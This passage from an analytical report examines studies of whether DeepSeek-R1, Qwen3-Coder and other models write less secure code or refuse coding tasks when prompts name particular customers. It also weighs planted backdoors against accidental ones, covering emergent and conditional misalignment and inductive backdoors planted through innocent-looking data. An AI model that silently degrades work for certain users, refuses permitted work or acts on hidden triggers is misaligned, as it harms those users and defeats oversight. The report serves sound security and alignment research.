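Even if these results are accurate, they do not resemble the backdoors that researchers have planted. Mada's models added their marker line to every piece of Linux code and to nothing else. R1 wrote insecure code just over a quarter of the time when the prompt mentioned Tibet, and about a fifth of the time when it mentioned nobody. Such a trigger would be of little use to an attacker. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggested that the increase was an unintended side effect of political training.

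### Refusals after a finished plan

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. This is the best-supported finding in the study, because chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size and a refusal is easy to recognise without a judge that scores code for security.

CrowdStrike could read the reasoning R1 produced before it refused. This reasoning sometimes included a remark that Falun Gong was a sensitive group and that helping it might be against policy. R1 then turned to the technical request and wrote a detailed plan, often with system requirements and pieces of code, but its final answer was only a one-sentence apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes that it must be part of the weights, since no outside filter was running.

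The conclusion about the weights is sound, and other research supports it. Naseh and colleagues also found political censorship in the copy of R1 that people can download and run privately. They identified sensitive subjects from articles removed from the Chinese internet, then collected questions on those subjects from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. After discarding questions that other companies' models flagged as unsafe, they had about 10,030 that R1 alone censored.

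The censorship Naseh and colleagues recorded took a different form, however. R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock reply, which was a positive statement about China in 97.3% of cases and a refusal in the rest. The type of request may explain the difference. Their questions were about sensitive subjects, while CrowdStrike's coding tasks were harmless and only the system prompt mentioned Falun Gong. R1 may therefore have started on CrowdStrike's tasks as usual and refused only when it had to produce something for the group.

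*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a gap between R1's reasoning and its answers. It compared the two on 99 heavily censored topics, including the Hong Kong protests and criticism of Xi Jinping. For nearly all of them, relevant keywords appeared more often in the reasoning than in the final answer. An auditor who reads only a model's answers would miss this gap, as would a customer whose software hides the reasoning.

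The term "kill switch" suggests that somebody deliberately designed this behaviour, which CrowdStrike has not shown. DeepSeek could have trained R1 to decline political conversations about Falun Gong, and the refusals could have spread to coding. Either way, they show that a released model's weights can link a customer's name to a different response on an ordinary programming task. A hidden government trigger would need a similar link, but to a harmful response that the user did not notice.

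Refusals also make the figures on insecure code harder to interpret. If R1 declined nearly half of the Falun Gong requests, fewer programs remained to score, and they may have been for easier or less sensitive tasks. CrowdStrike does not say whether it excluded refusals from the total or counted them as answers without vulnerabilities. The second method would make R1's code for Falun Gong look more secure than it was.

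### Kroiz and Singh's attempt to repeat the result

As part of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Kroiz and Singh tried four times to reproduce the finding. They reported their failure on the forum LessWrong in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*.

The first attempt followed CrowdStrike's method on a smaller scale. Kroiz and Singh gave R1 20 coding tasks, five times each, with two of CrowdStrike's most prominent triggers and with a control. A language model acted as judge and scored the code from 1 to 5. They saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control. In the second attempt, they asked the judge a simpler yes-or-no question, such as whether the code was vulnerable to one particular attack, and again found no difference.

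These two results are weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because 100 answers per prompt is too few to detect the effect reliably. Even if the true rates were exactly the 19% and 27.2% that CrowdStrike reported, a comparison of that size would reach statistical significance only about 28% of the time.

The scoring was a further problem. Readers of the post noticed that the judge rated 85% of R1's answers as vulnerable when the prompt contained no trigger, more than four times CrowdStrike's rate. One commenter at first suspected that the tasks were too hard or that the judge was raising false alarms. The researchers replied that either the tasks or the judge's instructions might be at fault, and that they had counted any score of 3 or more as vulnerable. A commenter who then read R1's answers concluded that the code really was that insecure.

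A baseline of 85% leaves little room for a trigger to raise the rate of vulnerable code. The same proportional increase in odds that took CrowdStrike's rate from 19% to 27.2% would take 85% to about 90%. With 100 answers per prompt, that difference is roughly one standard error. The high baseline also suggests that the two teams were measuring different things. CrowdStrike did not publish its 50 tasks, its judge's instructions or the score at which it called code vulnerable, so Kroiz and Singh had to devise their own.

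In their fourth attempt, they checked the code by static analysis, in which a program looks for known kinds of flaws without running the code, instead of relying on a language model's judgement. They used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests that Meta and CrowdStrike created. Again, the triggers made no noticeable difference. If CrowdStrike's two rates applied to these samples, a test of this size would detect the gap about two times in three, so this is the most informative of the failed attempts. However, static analysis is good at finding dangerous commands but much worse at detecting that something is missing, such as the login check in the Uyghur web application.

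In their third attempt, Kroiz and Singh tested whether triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. R1 solved the problems normally, even when the system prompt described a Falun Gong company that wanted to spread the movement's ideology and take over its Chinese competitors. On one set of problems, R1 began to refuse only after they added that the company was affiliated with a Falun Gong terrorist group.

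This result is harder to reconcile with CrowdStrike's than the lack of a difference in security. If R1 refuses 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, refusals should appear within the first few runs. The differences in wording and tasks may be enough to explain the discrepancy, or the teams may have used copies of R1 that behaved differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models and found that R1's answers differed markedly from those of the mostly Western comparison models. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show this divergence. A researcher who uses R1 through a hosting company might therefore miss behaviour that CrowdStrike saw in the raw weights.

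Kroiz and Singh wrote that their approach might explain their failure to repeat CrowdStrike's result, that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its test's design, and that neither of them had a background in security. They published mainly to warn others who might try the same thing.

Larger samples have overturned similar findings. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared how models handled questions sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and matched questions on other subjects. With eight questions of each kind, the gap was 75 percentage points for another DeepSeek model, V3-0324, and 88 points for the Chinese model Kimi K2. With 32 of each, the gaps were −3 and 9 points. CrowdStrike's test was far larger overall, but its published figure for Tibet comes from a small part of it.

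No other direct attempt to repeat the R1 test appears to have been published. Booz Allen and Hirundo later ran similar tests on other models, so their results cannot confirm or refute the figures for R1. CrowdStrike could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing its tasks and the rates for all 121 versions of the prompt, including those that mentioned a government organisation.

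## Booz Allen's test of five models with US government prompts

In May 2026, Booz Allen asked five released models to write the same programs with and without a US government agency as the named customer. This is the most direct public test of whether models in use today treat government work differently. The company's researchers said in a webinar published with *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* that the idea came from a job for a large commercial client that wanted to use Chinese models for programming. They noticed anomalies in the code one model wrote and designed the experiment to find out whether other models behaved the same way.

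### Models, tasks and prompts

Four of the models were Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the American comparison.

Booz Allen gave each model eight coding tasks. Four were to write a new program: a PayPal payment system, a web application with an administrators' panel, an internal admin console and a login system. Three were to add a feature to existing code, such as a second login step. The eighth was to audit an application of about 700 lines in which the company had planted ten vulnerabilities.

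The basic system prompt was a single line describing a helpful assistant that generates code, followed by a phrase naming the customer. The company used 26 phrases and a version without one, and counts all 27 as triggers. Ten phrases described American customers, including a federal agency, a defence contractor and a bank. Four described Chinese customers, seven touched on subjects sensitive in China, and one named an affiliate of the Islamic State. The other four named a football fan club, a personal blog, a hobby photographer and a restaurant as neutral controls. Much of the design follows CrowdStrike, which had used the same kind of system prompt and very similar PayPal and web application tasks.

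In other runs, one of five personas replaced the phrase. The neutral persona was a senior software engineer. An American persona worked on classified systems at a large US defence contractor, where all code would go through rigorous security review and had to meet federal security standards. A Chinese persona built personnel systems for a state-owned telecoms company under Chinese security standards, and a fourth did the same job for an American company under US standards. The fifth reviewed code for a federal agency and appeared only in the audit task.

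Booz Allen ran the prompts in English and Mandarin but has published findings only for English. It scored the code with static analysis, a review by a language model, and pattern matching, which searches the text for known signs of a flaw. A source at the company told Fox News that analysts also used manual checks. They looked for common flaws, such as passwords written into the code, outdated encryption and weaknesses that allow SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary form.

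### Changes in the security of the code

The main result is how much each model's vulnerability score changed when the prompt named a US federal agency as the customer, compared with when it named no customer. Booz Allen separately measured how often the models refused government tasks related to China.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US federal agency | Mean refusal rate on China-related government tasks |
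|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

A higher score means less secure code, so Qwen3-Coder's code became much less secure and Claude's somewhat more secure. Booz Allen also concluded that Chinese models generally wrote less secure code, but Kimi, which is Chinese, had the lowest vulnerability score of the five, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

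Booz Allen wrote that it did "not have proof at this point that code flaws are intentionally introduced", and that it had seen no backdoors in the code. In the webinar, Justin Page, its vice president for security research, compared the models to a builder who puts no secret gate in a castle wall but uses weaker mortar.

Other parts of the report are less cautious. Booz Allen calls the vulnerabilities "highly obfuscated" and says traditional tools cannot catch "this level of tradecraft", using a word that normally refers to spies' methods. But Page described the flaws as "standard things that you look for in software development", and two of the three scoring methods were ordinary automated checks. A password written into the code is among the easiest flaws for such a check to find. Booz Allen says the vulnerabilities passed standard scanners and code review, but it has not published how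 many each scanner missed, and it gives no examples of a concealed flaw.

### Sample size and scoring

The main report describes more than 2,800 trials, and the technical appendix gives a total of 3,389. Only 1,016 of these produced a vulnerability score. That is about 200 scored programs per model, or seven or eight for each combination of model and trigger if Booz Allen spread them evenly.

Booz Allen says it repeated key tests up to 15 times, but most other prompts must have had very few runs. Giving every task to every model in both languages under all 27 triggers takes 2,160 runs, which leaves about 1,200 for all the repeats, personas and refusal tests. Much of the test can hardly have had more than one run per prompt, a practice Booz Allen criticises in corporate buyers.

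A few runs are enough to detect a large effect. Suppose a model makes an average of one flaw per program when the prompt names nobody, and the flaws occur independently. A tester would need about 15 runs of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 130%. Detecting a rise of 20% would take about 430 runs, and a rise of 5% about 6,400. One bad design decision can cause several flaws, so real flaws tend to cluster, and the tester would probably need more runs than this.

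On these assumptions, the increase for Qwen3-Coder could well be real. With roughly 200 scored programs per model, the changes for MiniMax, DeepSeek and Claude are too small to distinguish from chance. Booz Allen (2026) nevertheless said in its press release that three of the four Chinese models wrote "significantly more vulnerable code". It has published no error bars or statistical tests, and one of the three models is DeepSeek, which had a rise of 5%.

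The way Booz Allen chose which tests to repeat could also have exaggerated the effects. Page said in the webinar that when the testing software finds a possible effect, it adds runs beyond the original plan until the result is statistically significant. If the early runs count towards the final figure, this procedure favours prompts that happened to look bad at the start. Adding runs until a result becomes significant also produces more false effects than the usual threshold implies. Counting only the new runs would fix this, but Booz Allen does not say whether it did so.

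It is also unclear why 70% of the runs have no score. Booz Allen attributes this to refusals, but the refusal rates in its chart average only 35% across the five models, and those are for tasks chosen for their political sensitivity. Audit tasks may explain part of the gap, since a model that lists flaws in someone else's code writes little that can be scored. The missing runs could distort the comparison. If a model refused simpler tasks more often when the prompt named a federal agency, the programs left to score would be for harder tasks, and the score would rise even if the model's work had not changed.

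Finally, Booz Allen doesn't make clear what the score measures. The chart in the main report shows an "aggregate vulnerability score" on a scale from 0 to 3.5, with no unit and no explanation of how the three methods combine. The appendix refers once to Kimi's "vulnerability density", which suggests a count of flaws relative to the amount of code.

If the score is a density, it depends on both the number of flaws and the length of the program. Booz Allen's presenters said that Claude wrote much more code when the customer was a federal agency, and that the Chinese models wrote less code than Claude, but they gave no line counts. A program with the same number of flaws but 22% more code would have a density 18% lower, which is the improvement reported for Claude. A change in length is unlikely to explain all of Qwen3-Coder's increase, because its programs would have to shrink by more than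 half, but it could explain much of the smaller changes.

It is also unclear how reliable the language model that reviewed the code was. Booz Allen has not published a check of that model against a human, although CrowdStrike published one for its judge. Booz Allen does not name the model or say whether it could see who the customer was.

### The comparisons that are missing

Booz Allen built good controls into its design but did not publish their results. The four neutral phrases are the most important, because they show how much the score changes when a prompt names a customer of no political interest. If Qwen3-Coder's score also doubled for a restaurant, the increase for a federal agency would not be evidence that the model treats government differently. The neutral phrases would also show how much of the variation is chance. With seven or eight runs per phrase and an average of one flaw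 per program, the scores for two phrases could easily differ by 50% even if neither phrase affected the model.

The phrases about China would help show whether the customer's nationality matters or only its being a government. "A US federal agency" implies a large institution with complicated requirements, and a model might write a longer program for any such customer, with more places for errors. If Qwen3-Coder's code was just as bad when the prompt named a Chinese central government agency, the American connection would be irrelevant. No phrase named the government of a third country, so even the complete results could not show whether the model treats the United States differently from, say, France.

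Booz Allen has not published the score for the phrase "for a US defense contractor", which was one of the 27 triggers. This is the largest gap in the evidence on military triggers. The headline figures concern a federal agency, which could be civilian or military.

The long personas might have filled this gap, but the American one was a poor match for the neutral one. It required code to meet strict security standards, while the neutral persona gave no security guidance. The extra instructions could improve a model's code and hide any decline caused by the mention of defence work. They could also produce an improvement like Claude's even if the customer's identity had no effect.

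Booz Allen's appendix labels the headline chart as a comparison between the baseline and the federal agency trigger, so the published figures probably come from the one-line phrase, which mentions no standards. The phrase may still lead models to follow standards. One presenter guessed that Claude wrote more code for a federal agency to meet US security frameworks.

The two telecoms engineers make a better comparison because the main difference between them is the country. They do the same job in the same industry, and both must meet security standards. Booz Allen has not published the results of that comparison, or how many of the ten planted flaws each model found for each persona. The audit task is a cleaner measure than the vulnerability score because the number of flaws is known in advance. If a model overlooked more of them when working for a federal agency, that would be a serious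 finding by itself.

### Refusals of military and political tasks

To measure refusals, Booz Allen wrote coding tasks for US agencies working on subjects that matter to Beijing. Some were military, such as building a war game about an invasion, monitoring naval activity in a disputed region, or auditing an American weapon's targeting software. Others were closer to police work or network defence, such as building a system to investigate intellectual property theft or a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group.

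The study's control prompts replaced China with Russia. The Volt Typhoon task, for example, had a counterpart about Cozy Bear, a group run by Russian intelligence. A model that refuses both versions is probably refusing that type of work, while one that refuses only the version about China is refusing work against China in particular. This control is the best idea in the study because it changes only the adversary and keeps the task and the American customer the same.

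The control is incomplete, however. Booz Allen says that each of its 20 prompts has two versions, but the appendix lists only 20 versions, 11 about China and nine about Russia. Two of the China versions have no Russian counterpart: an app for Chinese whistleblowers and a secure messaging app for the Uyghur diaspora. The first seems to be the example printed above the chart of refusal rates, so the prompt used to illustrate the finding has no Russian version on the list.

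Booz Allen also claims in the appendix that every Chinese vendor complied with the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases", but its own chart contradicts this. If the chart covers only the 11 prompts about China, all four Chinese models should have a refusal rate of 100%, and none does. If it averages over all 20 prompts, each should have a rate of 55%. Qwen3-Coder, at 54%, would fit that reading, but MiniMax, at 80%, must have refused about half the prompts about Russia. DeepSeek, at 8%, must have complied with nearly all the prompts about China on either reading.

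In the webinar, Page stated the claim more loosely, saying that the models refused the Chinese version "every time or almost every time". He also said that all the refusal results the company reported followed this pattern. This may mean that Booz Allen reported only the prompts that showed the pattern, in which case the selection of prompts would partly explain it.

The Chinese models' refusal rates vary so much that it makes little sense to treat these models as a group. DeepSeek's rate of 8% is closer to Claude's 2% than to that of any other Chinese model. According to the presenters, Claude's few refusals mostly concerned offensive hacking or military campaigns and did not depend on whether the target was China or Russia.

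MiniMax's refusals may resemble Claude's more than the chart suggests. It most consistently refused requests to audit the security of code for an American weapons system, which Pentagon software teams do every day. Booz Allen presents this as political bias, but in one run the model's reasoning cited a general prohibition on military work that did not mention China. Such a rule would lead it to refuse many of the Russian tasks too, as a rate of 80% across all 20 prompts would require. Publishing separate Chinese and Russian rates for each model would settle the question.

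American models can be just as unhelpful with military subjects. In a test by FitzGerald and colleagues, GPT-5.2 refused far more often than DeepSeek-R1. They asked about military matters in general, whereas Booz Allen asked for code and chose subjects that would offend Beijing. Whether a model helps a soldier evidently depends heavily on which questions the tester picks.

A refusal can still harm a government user. The presenters gave the example of a security team whose model refuses to read the logs just after a break-in. However, the refusal rates are poor evidence that a model has a hidden tendency to write weaker code. Kimi refused about a third of the China-related tasks, but its code for a federal agency was no worse than its code for other users.

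### Reasoning, hidden rules and online access

Booz Allen could read the reasoning that three of the models, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, produced before answering. When asked to build a web application for a Falun Gong organisation, DeepSeek produced reasoning that mentioned China's ban on the movement and included a decision to decline. Kimi's refusals on similar subjects cited Chinese law in English.

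In one run, MiniMax cited a rule against "assistance with military or warfare activities" and then complied with the request. The task involved air defence and missile telemetry, the data that a missile sends back in flight. The system prompt was generic and named no government customer.

The resulting code contained six phantom imports, which are references to software libraries that do not exist. Semgrep, a static analysis tool, also flagged more problems in it than in any other code MiniMax wrote for a provocative prompt. Booz Allen treats this as a case of a rule silently lowering the quality of the work.

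The evidence for that reading is weak because it comes from one run. Missile telemetry is also more specialised than a login page, so a model might make more mistakes with it for ordinary reasons. Booz Allen would have needed a civilian task of similar difficulty, such as telemetry for a weather balloon, to show that the rule made a difference. Phantom imports are also a poor form of sabotage because the program usually fails as soon as someone runs it, although an attacker could exploit the error by publishing a malicious library under the missing name.

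Page said in the webinar that when a plain coding task mentioned a US federal agency, some models produced 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, and then wrote worse code. If this happens often, it would be important evidence linking the customer's identity to the decline in quality without a planted trigger. But readers cannot check the claim, because the reasoning that Booz Allen quotes in the appendix comes from prompts about subjects such as Falun Gong and missiles. The pattern also cannot explain the main result, because Qwen3-Coder is not among the three models that Booz Allen lists as showing their reasoning, and the scores of those three rose by only 20%, 5% and 0%.

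How Booz Allen accessed the models affects how to interpret these examples. The company lists both online and local access among the conditions it varied. But a representative told Fox News that the team used the Chinese models online and did not download them. Lennart Heim, the independent AI researcher, told the outlet that Chinese models may be more prone to bias when people use them online.

An online service can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The operator can add instructions that the customer never sees, filter the answers or run a different version of the model. Such changes may explain why DeepSeek-R1 and its Amazon-hosted copy differed on China-sensitive questions, although *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found them nearly indistinguishable on a comparison set of other questions.

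MiniMax's reasoning fits Heim's concern fairly well. The phrase "According to my instructions" introduces the ban on military work, although Booz Allen supplied a generic system prompt. Booz Allen assumes that the model learned the rule in training, but the rule could also have come from hidden instructions added by the service. If so, it might not affect an agency that ran the weights on its own machines. Repeating the request on a downloaded copy would distinguish the two explanations.

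### Objections, replies and commercial interest

Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the report's stronger claims "are not fully supported as presented". He thought Booz Allen had not published enough to establish the cause or to generalise about Chinese models, and he found the prompts unnatural.

Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is "a best practice in both defensive and offensive evaluations". In the webinar, its presenters responded to the same criticism from an unnamed "researcher in Europe". They argued that ordinary developers are less careful than AI researchers, and that someone at a start-up may well tell a model that a login page has to be production-ready because it is going into a government contract.

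Olejnik's objection to the wording is his weaker point, because a coding agent may find the customer's name in the files it opens. Still, no one has shown that a file header has the same effect as a phrase in the system prompt. Booz Allen could have tested this by putting the agency's name in the existing code that the models had to modify and leaving it out of the prompt.

His point about generalising is much stronger. Two of the four Chinese models barely changed, and Claude is the only evidence that American models behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6 was also an expensive model from a leading laboratory, while companies choose the Chinese models largely because they are cheap. A fairer comparison would have included inexpensive American open-weight models. Without them, Booz Allen cannot tell whether the difference comes from a model's country of origin or its quality.

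Heim was more sympathetic. He told Fox News that it "seems like a credible study" and that the overall findings did not surprise him, partly because CrowdStrike had reported something similar. But he expected the difference in security to be "probably not that large in practice". Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek did not respond to the outlet's requests for comment.

Booz Allen has a financial interest in the subject because, as Help Net Security notes, it sells AI evaluation services and government technology work. In its report, Booz Allen calls for the government to block Chinese models from its own systems and from critical infrastructure. The company also says that the United States needs better ways to evaluate foreign models, and mentions that it has invested in the tools to do so. The financial interest is a reason to publish the scoring method and control results so that someone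 with no stake could check them, though it does not make the measurements wrong.

### A later test of Qwen3-Coder

No independent team appears to have repeated Booz Allen's full test. The closest follow-up is Hirundo's October 2026 study of Qwen3-Coder, which Luria describes. It covers only that model, which had the largest increase in Booz Allen's test, but it avoids several of the earlier study's weaknesses.

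Hirundo ran a compact version of Qwen3-Coder on its own machines, so no online service could have added hidden instructions. Hirundo asked for the same program each time, a web service in which users sign up, log in and store a private secret, and changed only the customer's name. The model built 190 apps for each customer. Hirundo then attacked each running app with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark for the security of generated code, rather than relying on a score of suspected flaws. It counted an app as hackable if at least one attack worked.

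The 19% gap between the US and Chinese defence contractors is relative. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, gives the underlying rates of hackable apps as 70% and 59%, a difference of 11 percentage points. With 190 apps in each group, that is about 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large 2% to 3% of the time. This is moderate evidence of a real difference, though somewhat weakened because Hirundo compared several customers and more than one kind of flaw.

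This appears to be the only published figure for code written for a defence customer. It supports Booz Allen's claim that Qwen3-Coder responds to the customer's identity, but it does not confirm the 130%. Booz Allen compared a federal agency with no customer, while Luria's headline figure compares an American customer with a Chinese one. Booz Allen also counted flaws, which have no upper limit, while Luria measured the share of apps that were hackable, and a share of 59% can rise by at most about 70% before it reaches every app. Luria's figures do show that most of this model's apps were insecure whichever contractor had ordered them, and that the American contractor's apps were insecure somewhat more often.

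When Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code, the US contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for neutral customers, though this comparison used only 70 apps per prompt. The neutral prompts included the football fan club from Booz Allen's list of controls, so Hirundo made one of the comparisons that Booz Allen had not published.

The choice of apps is a weakness. BaxBench normally scores only programs that pass a full check that they work. Luria explains that this would have excluded most of the compact model's programs, so Hirundo tested every app that would run. Many of the hackable apps were probably too faulty for anyone to deploy, and the result could partly reflect how often the model failed to finish the job for each customer.

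Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, took the study as a sign that developers can remove political bias from open-weight models. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in a blog post, *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, that he wanted more details of how Hirundo had done this. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reported that, as of 1 November, no third party had replicated the study and the Qwen team had not responded.

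## Whether context-dependent flaws need a deliberate cause

If the results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder are right, these models write somewhat worse code for certain customers. Someone may have trained them to do so, but the flaws could also be a by-product of training meant to control what the models say about politics, or an ordinary reaction to a changed prompt. CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to say why R1's code varied, and later tests have not established the cause.

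### The case for intent

Six days after CrowdStrike published its study, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security research institute in Washington, argued that the flaws may be deliberate. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) says that Chinese models "don't simply follow the Communist Party line" but act on it. The flaws would let hackers steal data or take over systems remotely, and FDD connects them with Chinese cyber espionage. It adds that Beijing has pushed companies towards open models partly to gain foreign customers who depend on them. In their joint report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee argue more broadly that a company that adopts a model also takes on the priorities of its developers, and that "increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing".

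Chinese law gives the government power over those developers. According to CrowdStrike, Article 4.1 of China's rules on generative AI services requires providers to "adhere to core socialist values", and the law prohibits content that could incite subversion, endanger national security or undermine national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so officials who wanted a trigger would know whom to approach.

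Planting a trigger would also add little to the cost of training a large model. The demonstration that trained five models to recognise Linux code cost about $30 in computing.

All this shows that a developer could plant a trigger and that Beijing might want one, but it doesn't connect either point to the flaws that testers found. To make that connection, FDD says that R1 added the vulnerabilities only after it had finished reasoning, which FDD takes as a sign of inherent bias rather than poor training data. But CrowdStrike described that pattern only for refusals. The pattern would prove little about flaws anyway, because a reasoning model always writes its final code after its reasoning. FDD's title also claims more than its argument supports, because a bias can be inherent without being intended.

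The legal argument has a similar gap. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* says that DeepSeek "chose to embed censorship at the model level" to stay within the law. That is probably right, since the downloaded weights censor political topics without any outside filter. But choosing to censor doesn't show that DeepSeek also chose to make the model write insecure code, and none of the provisions CrowdStrike describes requires insecure code.

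The motive for sabotage is also less clear than it seems. If Beijing wants foreign companies to depend on Chinese models, it has a reason not to sabotage them in a way that any customer can discover by running the weights. The reported flaws are also common ones that any hacker could exploit, such as missing login checks, whereas a spy agency would presumably prefer a flaw that only it knew to look for.

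Common flaws would be useful to a saboteur because they look like honest mistakes. But these tests could not then tell sabotage from sloppy work, so the results could not count as evidence for sabotage.

In September 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Washington Post that people had worried about this kind of degradation "largely without evidence", as Tom's Hardware reported. There is now some evidence of the degradation, but still none that it is intentional. Lennart Heim called deliberate triggers of this sort implausible and doubted that the developers had added them, though he told Fox News that it was "certainly possible" to build a sleeper agent into such models.

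### Political training as an accidental cause

Heim thought fine-tuning to match the Chinese Communist Party's line was the more likely cause. CrowdStrike had suggested emergent misalignment as a mechanism, in which a model trained on something narrow starts behaving badly in many other areas.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, February 2025) described the effect, and a follow-up written mostly by members of the original team, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), summarises it. The original team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the answers contained security holes and no warning about them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. It gave bad answers to about 20% of a set of open-ended questions, and to 65% when the wording resembled a coding task. In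 another variant, the model behaved badly only when the prompt contained a trigger.

Models trained on secure code stayed normal, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Since the insecure code was identical, the difference must lie in what the examples implied about the assistant. On one interpretation, a model that learns to secretly put security holes in people's code also learns to be the kind of assistant that would do this, and behaves like one on other subjects too.

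CrowdStrike proposes that political training led R1 to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with negative characteristics, and that this association then made its code less secure. This is the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found when they trained a model on insecure code and it developed bad attitudes. No experiment appears to have tested CrowdStrike's explanation by giving a clean model the kind of political training Chinese models receive and then measuring the security of its code.

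In the closest experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give confidently false answers to trivia questions. Training on propaganda is arguably similar, because it teaches a model to mislead people about a limited set of subjects. When the researchers repeated the system prompt they had used in training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 12% to 22% of the time, depending on which model had written the training examples. Training on narrow falsehoods can therefore have wide effects, but the researchers scored answers to open-ended questions, not code.

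Chinese models are also susceptible to emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work that produced it in Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and Dubiński and colleagues produced the conditional kind in DeepSeek-V3.1. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the same fine-tuning made a model much worse on some questions than on others. This variation might help explain why Qwen3-Coder changed a great deal in Booz Allen's test and Kimi not at all, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since almost any pattern of results would fit it.

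In the experiments, a misaligned model behaved badly on many subjects when the cue was present. If emergent misalignment explains R1's insecure code, R1 should also give worse medical or financial advice to someone who mentions Falun Gong. CrowdStrike did not report testing this, though the test would be easy to run.

The best evidence that political training matters comes from Hirundo's work on Qwen3-Coder. Besides the two gaps affecting the US defence contractor, Luria reports that apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets. All three gaps disappeared after Hirundo removed the model's political alignment, and the retrained model produced working apps as often as the original on ten other coding tasks.

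One would expect that if the political training had caused the gaps. But any retraining changes the weights, and this alone might erase a small difference between customers. Retraining a copy to the same extent on something unrelated would show whether the effect came from removing the politics.

### Triggers that nobody planted

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen saw bad behaviour that depended on context, whereas emergent misalignment in its basic form makes a model worse for everyone. Dubiński and colleagues showed that context-dependent bad behaviour can arise without anyone intending it.

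Researchers studied ways developers try to prevent or repair emergent misalignment, such as diluting the bad training examples with good ones. These methods appeared to work on the usual tests. But when the researchers changed the test questions to resemble the bad examples, the bad behaviour came back. They call this conditional misalignment and say it resembles a backdoor that is "learned incidentally from training data rather than inserted on purpose".

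In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained something poisonous if they involved fish and were harmless otherwise. The model then answered ordinary questions normally, but when the same questions had a maritime theme, it sometimes gave harmful answers unrelated to cooking. It did so 1.4% to 8.7% of the time on the three questions the researchers highlight. The maritime theme had become a context trigger, although the training examples linked the sea only to recipes.

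The effect was stronger with insecure code. After training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers laid out like code, 22% of its answers were misaligned, as were 31% of GPT-4.1's. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good conversations. It still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with that prompt, about ten times as often as without it.

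These experiments were small and artificial, but something similar has happened in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues describe work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models learned to cheat on tasks and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training then removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

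A developer could create the same situation by accident by training a model on political examples and then on ordinary coding. The model would look normal in most tests but behave worse when a prompt resembled the political material. This explanation fits CrowdStrike's results reasonably well but Booz Allen's less well, because a login page for an unnamed federal agency has little in common with Taiwan or Falun Gong. It would explain Booz Allen's results only if the political training had also taught the model to treat the US government as an opponent.

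A model might infer a trigger and a harmful behaviour from a wider pattern in its training data, without ever seeing the two paired. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, calls this an inductive backdoor, to distinguish it from an ordinary backdoor, which repeats a pairing the model saw in training. For example, a model trained only on polite letters written by officials of one country might infer how those officials would treat a rival country and become unhelpful when a user from there appeared, even though no letter mentioned the rival.

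The same paper includes an experiment in which every training answer was harmless by itself. The answers were personal details, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and they appeared only with a distinctive format. The model normally acted like ChatGPT, but when a prompt used that format, it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. In Dubiński and colleagues' version of the experiment, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

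Inductive backdoors make accidental triggers more plausible, because a model can acquire a trigger that its developer never thought of. But a careful saboteur could also use them to plant a trigger deliberately, using only training examples that look innocent.

### Ordinary sensitivity to wording

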